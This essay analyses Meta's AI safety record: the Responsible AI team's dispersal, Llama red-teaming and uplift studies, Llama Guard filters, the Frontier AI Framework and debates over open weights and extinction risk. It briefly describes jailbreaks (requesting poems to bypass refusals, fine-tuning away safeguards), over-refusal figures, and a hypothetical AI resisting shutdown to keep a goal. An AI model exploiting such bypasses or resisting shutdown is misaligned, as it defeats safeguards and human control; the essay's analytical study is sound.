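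A separate reporting line gets an objection heard, but does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* cites reports from 2020 that Facebook's leaders had blocked internal efforts to reduce extreme content because they feared it would hurt profits. Meta's AI organization was still centralized at the time.

Kompella advises his clients both to involve ethics specialists during development and to keep a separate governance layer to oversee risk, legal matters and compliance. This seems right, since people who help build a product are badly placed to judge it impartially. The important question about November 2023 is therefore what central oversight Meta kept after it dispersed RAI.

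Meta did have some central oversight later. In February 2026 Sherman told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Meta put proposed AI changes through an internal risk process before release. Asked about the danger of human extinction, he said that Meta had teams that "literally just think about this", according to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In that answer he did not say whom those teams reported to or when Meta had set them up. Their job also seems to differ from RAI's, since he went on to talk about weapons and cyberattacks.

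RAI had never had a general right to stop a launch, so when Meta broke up the team in 2023, it mainly gave up the possibility of a stronger central team. RAI had a name, a director and some experience of working across the company. A later chief executive, a regulator or a scandal could have led Meta to give it real authority, which would have been easier than rebuilding such a team from scattered members.

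### What evidence could settle it?

The two accounts differ about what happens when safety conflicts with a launch, so new safety work on Meta's generative AI products cannot show which is right. Meta released safety tools for Llama after the dispersal, but a product group would want such tools whether or not its specialists were free to object.

The best evidence would be a record of the launches that former RAI members tried to change or delay, and what happened in each case. It would also help to know who reviewed their performance and whether they could appeal to anyone outside the generative AI group. Staffing records could show how many of them still did responsible-AI work a year later and whether Meta replaced those who left. One could also compare how often Meta tested its feed and advertising systems for fairness before and after the move. If embedding worked as Meta described,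 that older work should have continued under an identifiable owner.

Little is public about what happened to the team beyond roughly where its members went, what Meta promised they would do, and the fact that the team had already shrunk. This is thin evidence, but it suggests Meta was more likely moving people to its top priority than redesigning its oversight. If it had been redesigning its oversight, it would probably have explained who was now responsible for what.

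Much more is known about a similar case at Microsoft, because someone gave Platformer a recording. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, the same size as RAI that year. It helped product teams foresee harm, in part with a role-playing game called Judgment Call. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and transferred most of the others within the company. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because "the pressures remain the same".

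Montgomery also insisted that the team was not going away. He said it was "evolving" so that more of the work would happen inside product teams. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans, and about five months later Microsoft eliminated the team.

Platformer also describes a dispute of the kind that would be informative in Meta's case. Members of Microsoft's ethics team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists almost perfectly, and they proposed blocking requests that used those artists' names. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in several test countries without this block. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

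At Microsoft, the same executive gave both the argument for embedding and the wish to move faster as explanations in a single meeting. Meta's talk of being "closer" to products therefore does not rule out haste as a reason for the transfer, although nobody has published a comparable recording from Meta. Microsoft did keep a central Office of Responsible AI to set rules, and a spokesperson told Bove that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics across the company. On paper, that is close to the mixture Kompella recommends. Meta did not mention an equivalent office in its November statement.

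The analysts who spoke to TechTarget suggested two other motives. Nikhil Lai of Forrester, a research firm, saw the dispersal as part of the year of efficiency. Cost-cutting explains the earlier layoffs better than the dispersal, because transferring people saves little money. Michael Bennett wondered whether Meta expected binding rules within a year and so had less use for internal ethical advice. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the month before, and European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act. But Meta sent most of the team to the group that built chatbots. A company preparing mainly for regulation would have had good reason to keep the team or move it to the legal department, since it had spent a year becoming a compliance team.

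The most likely explanation combines cost-cutting with the push into generative AI. Layoffs made RAI smaller, and the effort to catch up in generative AI probably determined where Meta moved the remaining staff. It is less certain that this effort was also why Meta ended the team, because the company had been moving AI staff into product groups since before ChatGPT existed.

### FAIR moves under the product chief

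Two months later Meta reorganized its research laboratory along similar lines. On January 18, 2024, Zuckerberg said in an Instagram video that Meta would bring FAIR and the generative AI group closer together and that its next services required "building full general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do most of the mental work a person can. Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024) pointed out that neither Meta nor its rivals could define the term clearly or say how they would know they had achieved it. Zuckerberg also wanted to release the result openly, promising in a caption quoted by VentureBeat to "open source it responsibly".

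This was a change of direction for Meta. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, recalls that Pesenti had dismissed AGI as "technobabble" and that Meta's product teams had mostly wanted AI for particular tasks, such as tagging photographs or finding fake accounts. Kahn thought the announcement was aimed largely at researchers OpenAI and others were hiring away. Zuckerberg more or less confirmed this, saying that many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. He also advertised the computing power they would have, including 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

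The change was looser than the merger Kahn describes. Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, and LeCun had reported to Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and would now report to Cox, as the generative AI group already did. Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg* that FAIR had previously "operated pretty independently", that Bosworth himself had suggested the move, and that it would not "feel that different". Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that FAIR was still a separate unit in May 2025, when Meta next rearranged its AI teams and moved only a FAIR group working on multimedia into the new structure.

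Even a loose realignment mattered for safety, because it put so many people under one executive. Cox was now responsible for Meta's main consumer products, the group that trained Llama, the laboratory that Meta credited with its research on safer AI, and most of the former RAI team. If a specialist in the generative AI group objected to a launch and escalated the objection, it would eventually reach the person in charge of launching products. FAIR's researchers could also no longer raise concerns through Bosworth. He was not neutral, since he ran a product division, but he was not responsible for Llama.

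Cox's note to staff, which Heath obtained, can support a more favourable interpretation. Cox made Llama the main vehicle for progress towards AGI and promised a "streamlined development process" that would deal with legal, policy and brand issues consistently. A single process might catch problems that two separate organizations would have missed, though it might also just be quicker. Legal, policy and brand issues are all risks to Meta, and the passage Heath quotes does not mention harm to anyone else.

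The announcement also casts doubt on the cost-cutting explanation. Zuckerberg told Heath that efficiency had taken more of his time than anything else in 2023 and would take perhaps a tenth as much in 2024. He said it was "fun" to be building again instead of cutting. He was still interested in some kinds of safety, and planned to give integrity work more attention because so many countries were holding elections that year. But he announced no new central team for responsible AI, even though Meta could clearly afford one, since a few dozen salaries would have cost very little compared with hundreds of thousands of chips.

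Meta's public position on longer-term risks also lagged behind its new goal. In November 2023 Sherman told the Communications and Digital Committee that "sci-fi-style superintelligence" was by most accounts "pretty far away", but that Meta obviously needed to think about it. Nine weeks later Zuckerberg made general intelligence the company's stated aim. That is a less demanding goal than superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Meta took another year to publish its first framework for catastrophic risk.

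## What safety work went into the Llama models?

Meta published more safety testing for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, even though it had dispersed the RAI team between the two releases. It published much less for Llama 4, although by then it had adopted its first written rules on catastrophic risk.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 and an accompanying research paper, *Llama 2* (2023), four months before the dispersal. More than 350 people had red-teamed the model, and the paper lists their areas of expertise, which include election fraud, creative writing and responsible AI.

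The testers found that early versions would call a request inappropriate and then answer it, and that asking for a song or a poem got around most refusals. Meta used such findings in training and tested again. It measured progress by the number of successful attacks a tester could write per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model.

The safety training had three steps. First, annotators wrote risky prompts along with good answers, and the model learned to imitate the answers. The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several answers and chose the safest, Meta trained a "reward model" to predict their choices, and Llama 2 learned to write answers that this reward model scored highly. Meta had another reward model for helpfulness, so it needed a rule for combining the two:

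reward = safety score, if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Under this rule, helpfulness cannot make up for a clearly unsafe answer. In the third step, context distillation, Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before risky prompts, collected the answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. The technique made some good answers vague, so Meta used it only where it improved the safety score.

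Meta also ran an experiment relevant to the alignment tax, the loss of usefulness that safety training can cause. It trained six versions of the model, each with the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful answers and between zero and about 100,000 examples of safety data. With more safety data, the model handled risky prompts much better, and its average helpfulness score stayed the same. It refused more harmless requests, but still only about 0.05 percent of those in the helpfulness tests. It had more trouble with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The helpfulness and safety scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they are only weak evidence that safety training mainly required staff and time rather than making the product worse.

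For the final comparison, three raters judged each model's answers to nearly 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, and Meta counted the two lowest grades as violations. Llama 2's chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of every rival tested. ChatGPT and the open model Falcon had the next-lowest rates, followed by the open models MPT and Vicuna. Meta warned that the results depended on its choice of prompts and on subjective guidelines. In a separate test, safety training reduced the largest model's rate of toxic output from 24.6 percent to 0.01 percent.

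Meta wrote much less about catastrophic risk. It tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and described the findings as "marginal" and "mitigated". It gave no figures and did not describe the tests.

Meta applied safety training only to the chat models. It also released the underlying pretrained models without this training. Meta had chosen not to filter toxic text out of their training data, partly because a filter can also remove text about some demographic groups. It told developers to add their own safety training before using the pretrained models.

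### Llama 3 and the uplift studies

A year later, Meta assessed Llama 3's marginal risk by testing for "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker beyond what existing tools such as web search provide. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two such studies with human participants, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons.

The hacking study was part of CyberSecEval, Meta's set of tests for the security risks of language models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest account of it. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half in technical jobs without that expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B, the largest model. They recorded how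 many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

When using the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase, while experts completed 6 percent fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

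The design cannot rule out a useful amount of help, though. Results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, and a 22 percent improvement would matter if it were real. Everyone also did the stage without the model first, so practice may have improved the second set of results. Some volunteers were in a hurry by then because the session had run into their meetings. A second group that did both stages without the model would have shown how much practice and haste affected the results.

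CyberSecEval's other tests need no human attackers. In one, Llama 3 tried to carry out a ransomware attack by itself, entering commands on one virtual machine to break into another. It found open ports and sometimes recognized a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried more advanced prompting, extra training or better tools, all of which a determined attacker could add to an open-weight model. In another test, the model had to exploit flaws in very small programs, and the 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20 percent. For a test of deceptive emails and messages, the researchers rightly used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do if someone removed its safety training.

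The study of chemical and biological weapons was better designed because it had a control group. Teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, a program for running code and a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans on scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success at each stage, from acquiring materials to delivery.

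Llama 3 did not significantly improve the scores, either overall or for chemical and biological attacks separately. Meta judged the risk from release to be low. It had checked beforehand that it would have enough participants, but did not publish the number, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the study could have missed. The result agrees with a 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which found no significant increase in risk in any study that compared access to a language model with internet access alone. The review also pointed out that an attacker needs more than knowledge.

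These findings cover the models of 2023 and 2024 and are not evidence that later ones are safe. They also record what Meta thought worth testing. Meta designed a controlled experiment for a risk that the Llama 2 paper had covered in a couple of sentences.

### Purple Llama, and what happens when the filters are off

Meta releases its safety tools through a project called Purple Llama. The name combines red teaming, which attacks a system, with blue teaming, which defends it. The attacking part is CyberSecEval, and the defensive part is mainly filters that a developer can put around a model.

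Llama Guard, the best known of these filters, is a language model. Version 3 is a small Llama 3 model that Meta trained to check a user's prompt, the main model's answer or both for 13 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. The developer can then block whatever it flags. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes the next version, which checks images as well as text. Two smaller tools are Prompt Guard, which looks for text that tries to override a model's instructions, and Code Shield, which scans the code a model writes for known security flaws.

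Llama Guard 3 reduced violations by 65 percent on average in Meta's tests. In English, checking both prompts and answers removed 86 percent of violations but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. This trade-off is a clearer example of an alignment tax than anything in the Llama 2 results. Developers who want a chatbot that refuses fewer requests also have a reason to leave the filter off.

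Meta considers developers responsible for deciding whether to use the filters. Wan and colleagues expected developers to use them "as a matter of best practice" and accounted for them when assessing the overall risk to applications. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids certain uses of the model, including weapons development, and violating the policy breaks the terms of the licence.

This is a reasonable division of labour when the developer is honest. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot knows its customers better than Meta does and can choose suitable filters. The filters protect such a developer from hostile users, but someone who downloads the weights to plan a crime will leave Llama Guard off and ignore the licence, and Meta has no way to notice. Wan and colleagues addressed several of their recommendations to cloud companies that host Llama for others and can monitor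 how customers use it.

Meta alone decides whether to publish the weights, so it cannot pass on responsibility for that decision. The decision should rest on evidence of what the model can do with every filter off and its refusals trained away. For an open-weight developer, the uplift studies therefore matter more than the violation rates, which Meta reported in more detail.

### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

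Meta did not publish a comparable account of Llama 4. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, found no research paper for it. The main source is the model card, in which Meta (2025) named three critical risks: cyberattacks, harm to children, and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

For weapons, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to see whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors", but it did not give the result. For cyberattacks, it concluded that Llama 4 did not introduce a risk that could plausibly enable a catastrophe, but it gave no scores. The model card omits violation rates and the number of red teamers, and does not mention a controlled study with human participants.

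Meta said more about making Llama 4 less restrictive. It put "great emphasis" on reducing refusals of harmless requests and removed "preachy and overly moralizing language". Meta had already acknowledged in the Llama 2 paper that excessive refusals were a problem. That paper reported figures for both harmful answers and mistaken refusals, but the Llama 4 card has neither, so readers cannot tell whether Llama 4 also became more willing to answer harmful requests. Meta generally trained the model against "a standard set of risks" and left developers "in the driver seat" for the rest.

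The *Meta Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI companies on what they disclose, reached a similar conclusion. It gave Meta credit for naming the risks it had considered and for publishing risk thresholds. It gave no credit for test results, naming outside evaluators, or showing how much the safety training had helped. The scoring is strict, since a company must publish precise numbers to get the point for results. Meta had published many such numbers for Llama 3.

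### Promises to governments

Meta made its first formal promises in July 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), the first was to red-team models, internally and with outsiders, for dangers that included biological and cyber risks. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognize AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Meta dispersed the RAI team four months after agreeing to the commitment on risks to society, which included "empowering trust and safety teams".

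The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4. Read literally, they did not cover Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, or even Llama 3.1 405B, which only matched the best models. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which would include each new flagship Llama.

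Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Meta was among the six highest scorers out of 16 companies, with at least 60 percent, compared with an average of 53 percent and OpenAI's 83 percent. Meta and ten other companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies may have good reasons not to describe their security. Theft is also a smaller concern for Meta because it publishes most of its weights, though this doesn't apply to its unreleased models. Wang and colleagues saw a more basic problem in the lack of any system for monitoring whether companies kept the commitments.

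In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Meta published its own, the Frontier AI Framework, on February 3, 2025.

### The Frontier AI Framework

The framework covers two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta listed three catastrophic outcomes for each. The cyber outcomes are a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, the automatic discovery and use of serious unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud that causes widespread economic damage. The chemical and biological outcomes range from unskilled people obtaining known weapons to experts developing new ones.

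Each outcome has at least one "threat scenario", a description of an essential part of the path to it. Meta first checks whether a model has the abilities the scenario requires. If it does, further tests show how much it would help, and Meta assigns it to one of three levels:

| Level | Test | Access inside Meta | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | A few experts | Stop development |
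| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a full scenario | A core research team | Withhold the model and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Depends on the planned release | May release it, with safeguards that depend on the tests |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that model. Meta sets no numerical thresholds because it considers the science of evaluation too immature. Experts assess the evidence, the relevant research or product teams review the remaining risk, and a leadership team decides whether to release the model. Meta therefore had some form of central review by early 2025, but the framework does not give a separate safety team a veto.

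If Meta expected a new model to be far better at programming than anything available, it would begin with a threat-modelling exercise, in which experts look for new dangers. It would then give an early version of the model difficult hacking challenges, because the automated break-in scenario requires professional skill. If the model failed them, Meta would continue training and test again later. If the model still failed at the end of training, it would be at the moderate level for this scenario and Meta could release it.

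Suppose the model passes the challenges, and hackers who use it do much better than a control group, but it cannot complete a break-in by itself. It is then at the high level, and Meta must reduce the risk before releasing it. Training the model to refuse such requests and adding a filter might be enough for a closed service, but should not be enough for open weights, because an attacker could remove both. The framework requires tests to account for the planned form of release, so the same model could be at the moderate level as a closed service and at the high level as a download.

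If the model can break into well-protected companies cheaply and without help, Meta must pause development. It then looks for ways to reduce the risk and checks whether any other obstacle still prevents the catastrophe. If one does, Meta can add it to the framework as a new threat scenario and reclassify the model, perhaps as high risk. Otherwise, development stays paused until Meta finds adequate safeguards.

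The classification could be lower if a rival had released an equally capable model a few months earlier. Attackers might then carry out the scenario with the rival's model, so Meta's would no longer "uniquely" enable it. The high level might not apply either, because the control group in an uplift study can use "existing AI models", including the rival's. Meta could therefore argue that its model was at the moderate level and publish the weights. One could object that a closed model that refuses to help attackers is not a real substitute, but the framework does not settle whether it counts as one.

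This matters a great deal for a trailing developer, whose models will seldom do anything that a leader's model cannot already do. The framework's scope has the same effect. One passage covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and another covers only those that exceed them. Llama 4 arguably fell outside both definitions, although Meta used the framework's terms to describe the model's cyber tests.

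### Criticism and Meta's reasons

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* commended Meta for keeping its Seoul promise but found it unclear what "uniquely" meant in the framework's phrase "uniquely enable". In the 2026 version, Meta replaced that phrase with "substantially contribute", which is easier for a model to meet. The paper also objected that the framework dealt only with people misusing AI, when experts expected more independent AI agents to become a major trend.

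The option to add a new scenario after a model has reached the critical level is also open to criticism, because Meta would be rewriting its rules when it had most to gain from a lenient reading. Meta defended the option by arguing that a catastrophe usually depends on many steps outside the model, so success at one step does not make the catastrophe possible. That is true, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if someone other than Meta had to agree.

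Meta argued mainly for basing the thresholds on outcomes instead of abilities. It reasoned that defenders and attackers can use the same skill to find a security flaw, so a rule based on the skill alone would hold back useful models. Meta also expected the list of disasters worth preventing to change more slowly than the list of things AI can do, and it wanted to focus on urgent dangers over "theoretical risks". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this approach as one of several emerging in the industry, and notes that thresholds based only on abilities may not account for how people would use a system. Meta is a member of the Forum, an industry body.

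These are good arguments for looking at outcomes, but not for the "uniquely" test. A company can ask how much its model would contribute to a disaster without asking whether the disaster would be impossible otherwise. Several developers could each release a model that makes the same attack easier without any of them being uniquely responsible.

### Did the effort rise or fall after the dispersal?

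Documented work on catastrophic risk clearly rose in the first eight months after the dispersal. The first versions of Llama Guard and CyberSecEval date from 2023, so Meta must have started them before then or very soon after. The uplift studies followed in 2024, and the framework in February 2025. Two months later, Meta disclosed far less about its tests in the Llama 4 model card. It may have done more testing than it described, but nobody outside the company can check.

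The kind of work RAI was known for had already become less visible. For Llama 2, Meta counted how often pronouns and terms for religion, nationality, ethnicity and other identities appeared in the training data, and it measured whether the model wrote more positively about some groups than others. Neither the safety section of the Llama 3 paper nor the Llama 4 model card reports tests of this kind. Meta also described its Llama 3 red team as including experts in "cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI, and integrity", while the Llama 4 card has almost the same sentence without "responsible AI". This could be an accident of editing, but it is consistent with the absence of those tests.

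The dispersal is therefore a plausible cause of the decline in fairness testing, but an unlikely cause of the thin safety reporting on Llama 4, which came 17 months later. Meta's position in the AI race fits the timing better. Meta published its most thorough safety account in July 2024, when it had nearly caught up with the leaders, and its thinnest in April 2025, when it was far behind again. With only three generations of models, this could be a coincidence. Meta also published no research paper on how it built Llama 4, so the thin safety reporting may just be part of a general decline in documentation.

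## How did open weights and its leaders' views shape Meta's approach to safety?

From 2023 to 2025, Meta let outsiders download its main language models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best ones closed. Zuckerberg had commercial reasons for this policy, but he and LeCun also believed that wide release was safer. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta put in charge of its AI work in the summer of 2025, had written a few months earlier that some models would be too dangerous to release.

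### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it approved, saying they could help reduce problems such as bias and misinformation. Within days someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that outsiders who can examine a model may find and fix its weaknesses, and that open models could stop a few large companies from dominating AI. But they thought Meta should have expected the leak, and they saw no sign of a meaningful risk assessment. They wrote that when asked for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, ChatGPT refused but LLaMA wrote it.

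Anyone can write such a note without help, so the example is better evidence of LLaMA's missing safeguards than of a new danger. The senators also asked more searching questions about whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access there, and whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public. Meta published no such policy until its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025.

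Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The next month Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence. It had dropped the approval process, which had failed, and focused on safety training and red teaming for the chat models. Work on that scale probably began before the senators sent their letter, so the letter is unlikely to have prompted most of it.

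### Why Meta gave its models away

Zuckerberg explained the policy most fully in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that his "major reason" was Meta's experience with Apple. Many people use Facebook and Instagram on iPhones, where Apple's rules limit what Meta can build. If Meta came to depend as heavily on a rival's closed model, it would again have to accept another company's terms. Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become the industry standard instead, and thought this would happen only if Meta's models stayed open "generation after generation".

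Giving models away also cost Meta little. OpenAI charges for its models and would lose customers if it gave away its best one. Meta sells advertising, and Zuckerberg pointed out in the essay that free models did not undercut its revenue. Meta could also gain, since outside developers would write tools for Llama and find cheaper ways to run it.

These reasons are strongest for a company that is behind. Few customers would have paid much for Llama 2 when GPT-4 was available, so Meta gave up little revenue by releasing it. A good free model could also limit what the leading companies could charge and attract developers who would otherwise build on their services. In their letter, the senators noted that LeCun had called open models key to Meta's commercial success.

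If openness was itself a way to compete, Meta's release strategy and the AI race are connected explanations of its safety work. Meta's position in the race would partly explain why it released open weights, and releasing them would explain why it lacked control over the models afterward.

Competition was probably not Meta's only reason for releasing open weights. LeCun had advocated open research for much of his career, and his side of the company developed the first LLaMA for release to researchers. Zuckerberg published his strongest defence of openness in the month when Meta had almost caught up with the leading developers. A company that gave models away only because they were second-best would have been tempted to start charging at that point. But Meta's later conduct fits the competitive explanation better, because it kept Muse Spark closed when that model made it competitive again.

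Zuckerberg calls the policy "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of the term, said in July 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use.

### Are open weights safer?

Supporters of open weights argue first that releasing them allows more scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's inner workings, retrain it and test defences without asking its developer for permission. A closed service allows much less of this. Defenders can also run an open model on their own computers. In 2026 Zuckerberg said that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had relied on such models to patch weaknesses during a security incident.

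He also compared open models with open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people look for its flaws and everyone can install the fixes. The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse. People who run a web server want the fixes because flaws put them at risk, but someone using a model to plan an attack would rather have the unfixed version and can keep it.

Supporters also argue that the marginal risk is small. In its simplest form:

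marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

LeCun made this argument to TIME in January 2024. He said language models learn from public text and roughly repeat it, "which means you can get it from Google". He also said a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had found that existing models did not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons. Meta's own uplift studies of Llama 3 later had similar results.

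That evidence is good for the models it covers, but it goes out of date, and LeCun himself told TIME that future systems were "a different story". By early 2025, Wang and two co-authors wrote that some AI systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Such results make it hard to maintain that a model offers only what a search engine would find, although a high test score does not give anyone a laboratory or the skill to work in one.

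The second term of the formula also depends on what an attacker could use instead. Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at writing malware, but the closed service blocks nine requests out of ten. Releasing the open model then adds to the danger even though the ability already existed. The best comparison is therefore usually with other downloadable models. Meta's were among the best of those until late 2024, so Meta could trail OpenAI by a wide margin and still give attackers a more capable model to run without supervision.

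Opponents of open weights mainly point out that nobody can undo a release and that users can remove a model's safeguards. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* notes that research has shown how easily fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training, can strip out a model's refusals. Attackers could skip that step with Llama 2 because its pretrained models had no safety training. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months after release, the developer of a closed model can add a filter that day, but the old version of an open-weight model stays in circulation.

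One reply is that closed models are not secure either. The senators acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT to create malware and commit fraud. Such misuse narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it, because a closed developer can respond by banning users and changing the model.

The case for open weights is fairly strong for the models Meta released up to 2024, because tests found little added danger and many researchers and companies benefited. But those tests could not justify the next release, and because Meta could not correct mistakes in a model after releasing its weights, it needed better evidence beforehand than a developer that could. Its open-weight strategy was therefore a reason to test more thoroughly and report more fully, which is hard to reconcile with its thin account of Llama 4's tests.

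### Why LeCun rejected extinction risk

LeCun told TIME that the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence was "preposterous". He argued that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate, since the cleverest people are often not in charge and many have no desire to be. Humans seek influence because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, he said, while orangutans are not social and lack this drive. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) had already argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. On this view, AI systems will want to dominate only if engineers build in that goal, which would be pointless because nobody would buy such a product.

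The usual objection is that an AI system could resist human control without any such instinct. Most long-term goals are easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off. A system with the goal of keeping a factory running would therefore have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody had given it a will to live. LeCun's point about evolution does not answer this objection. He also said that "we set their goals", which assumes that training reliably produces the goals engineers intend, and many people who worry about extinction doubt that it does.

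LeCun also thought there was plenty of time, because language models were "not a path towards human-level intelligence". He supported this with a calculation that compares the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old child has seen:

text: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

sight: 20 million bytes per second × 3,600 seconds × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

By this estimate, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data. The interviewer objected that the text contains the recorded knowledge of humanity, while the child learns only basic facts about its surroundings. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is not in text. Counting bytes cannot resolve this disagreement, partly because what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before. LeCun also claimed that language models "can't really reason", which became less convincing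 when OpenAI released its first reasoning model eight months later.

If dangerous systems did appear, LeCun expected better ones to stop them. He described this as "my good AI against your bad AI" and compared the good systems to police and armies. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if everyone had open models. LeCun answered that many Americans already own powerful weapons, and then agreed that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

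Meta's first framework for catastrophic risk left out loss of control, as one would expect if the company shared LeCun's opinion. It is doubtful that he influenced the framework directly, since he had little to do with the later Llama models. Other leaders, such as the policy executive Rob Sherman, may simply have agreed with him.

### Zuckerberg before and after July 2025

In the July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg dismissed most safety objections to open models and wrote that openness would make the world "more prosperous and safer", TIME reported. TIME called the essay "a deft political move" because it presented Meta's strategy as a democratic cause.

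A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded about open releases. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed on July 30, 2025, said that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. He still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but he expected "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

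The change was smaller than it looks, because in January 2024 Zuckerberg had promised only that Meta would release general intelligence "responsibly". The letter also gave no test for deciding which models would stay closed. Meta may also have had commercial reasons for caution, as well as safety. Llama 4 had disappointed, Meta was spending billions of dollars on a new laboratory, and a model that matched the leading ones would be worth more if competitors could not download it.

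Zuckerberg's next long essay makes the safety explanation less convincing. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, he wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon" because Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running". If safety had been the main reason for keeping models closed, he would probably have explained why releasing them was acceptable again. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

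The 2026 essay also contains his fullest theory of AI safety. He rejects the idea of one AI system that is good for everyone, because people's values conflict and any such system would have to favour some over others. He would rely on a balance of power instead. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court without deserving to, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. He thinks the greatest danger would come from laboratories that trained powerful models and kept them for themselves.

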